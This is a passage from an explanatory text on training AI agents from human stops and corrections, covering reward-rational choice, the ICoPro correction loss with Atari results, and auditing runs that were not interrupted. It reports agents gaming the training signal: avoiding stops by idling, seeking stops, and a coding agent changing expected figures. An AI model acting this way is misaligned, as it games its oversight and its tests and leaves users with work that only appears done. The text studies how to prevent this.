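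Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turn the same idea into a formula for learning a reward. They treat a person who switches a robot off as choosing between two courses of events. In one, the robot does what it has done so far and then nothing more. In the other, it continues as planned. Under a possible reward function r:

probability of a stop = e^(β × r(stopped run)) / [e^(β × r(stopped run)) + e^(β × r(planned run))]

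The constant β represents how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is 1, the person has an 88 percent chance of stopping a planned run that is worth 2 less than the stopped one, and a 12 percent chance of stopping one that is worth 2 more. A stop therefore multiplies the odds of the first case relative to the second by about seven.

This reading gives a different answer about where the error began. In the coding run, steps 1 to 21 are the same whether the user stops the agent or lets it continue. If the reward is a sum over steps, those 21 steps cancel out, and the stop is evidence only about what the agent was going to do next. The user preferred a half-finished project to one in which the agent kept changing the expected figures. The trainer can learn from this that changing them is bad, which also counts against the changes the agent had already made. The false assumption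 at step 12 is not penalised unless the learned reward connects it to its consequences.

To use the formula, a trainer has to know what the agent would have done without the stop, which the log doesn't show. One way to find out is to restore the project to step 21 and let a copy of the agent continue. The advantage is that the agent learns a preference about its work. A stop counts as evidence about the reward but carries no penalty of its own.

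### Adding a task reward

If an agent avoids stops by avoiding work, the most direct remedy is to reward the work as well. Even a small reward for finishing would favour finishing over idling in the one-step example, and landing over hovering for the lander. The size of the penalty still matters, since the warehouse robot would have stayed inside despite having a good task reward.

It also helps if correcting the agent doesn't count against it. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, test such a combination. A proxy reward is one that only roughly describes what the designer wants. After the agent has acted, a supervisor looks through short extracts from its runs and may name a better action for a step. Nobody stops the agent or takes over. The method, ICoPro, learns action values from the proxy reward in the usual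 way and adds this loss for each corrected step:

loss = max over actions a of [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, supervisor's action)

The margin is 0 for the supervisor's action and a positive constant for all others. The loss reaches zero once the supervisor's action is worth more than every alternative by at least the margin. This loss changes which action the agent prefers in that situation without penalising it for needing the correction. On steps the supervisor has not corrected, a similar loss keeps the agent close to the choices of a recent version of itself.

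Jiang and colleagues tried this on a highway simulator and a set of Atari video games, using programs as supervisors that corrected at most 1 percent of the agent's steps. The table shows average scores in four of the games. The scores for corrections alone come from the better of two imitation methods.

| Game | Supervisor | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
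| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |

The combination was clearly better in three of these games and no better than imitation in Alien. Replacing up to a quarter of the corrections with random actions did little harm. When half were random, the agent played much better than an equally erratic supervisor.

In the Atari games, however, the supervisors had learned from the same proxy reward, so the results mainly show that corrections can speed up learning. They are weaker evidence that corrections can fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. A small test with human supervisors is more relevant. It used Seaquest, a submarine game, with a proxy reward that did not properly credit the rescue of divers. With fewer than 500 human corrections, the agent rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 1.9 for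 the programmed supervisor.

### Treating stops neutrally and checking the uninterrupted runs

Some stops have nothing to do with the agent's work, as when the user has to leave for a meeting. Deleting those runs can introduce a bias, and simply leaving out the penalty may not be enough. Reinforcement learning distinguishes between a run that has truly ended, after which no reward is possible, and one where only the recording has ended. If e is 1 for a stop that should count against the agent and 0 otherwise, the value that the last action should be trained towards is:

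if the run has truly ended: −e

if only the recording has ended: −e + γ × (estimated value of the next situation)

Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty for stops to zero but treated each stop as a true ending. The policy learned to avoid stops when it should have stayed unchanged, because each stop removed all the reward the agent could have expected afterwards. Its success rate collapsed. The same mistake can teach an agent to seek stops if it expects mostly penalties from then on, because a stop cancels them. With e at 0 and the second formula, a stop for a meeting leaves the agent's estimates almost unchanged. The trainer still has to know why the user stopped the run, which in many logs is the hardest part to establish.

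Finally, a trainer has to test the agent without the supervisor, because an agent can avoid interventions and still fail at its task, as the lander that never landed did. Pronovost and colleagues measured how often the supervisor stepped in, but they also ran every finished policy without the supervisor and measured its success at the task.

In the one-step example, 70 percent of runs end without a stop before training, and the agent finishes the job in 86 percent of those. After training with entropy, every run ends without a stop, but the agent finishes the job in only half. In a product, an auditor who read 100 uninterrupted runs from each version would easily see such a difference. For a coding agent, the audit should also count edits, clarifying questions and broken tool calls, because a change in any of these might explain a fall in stops.
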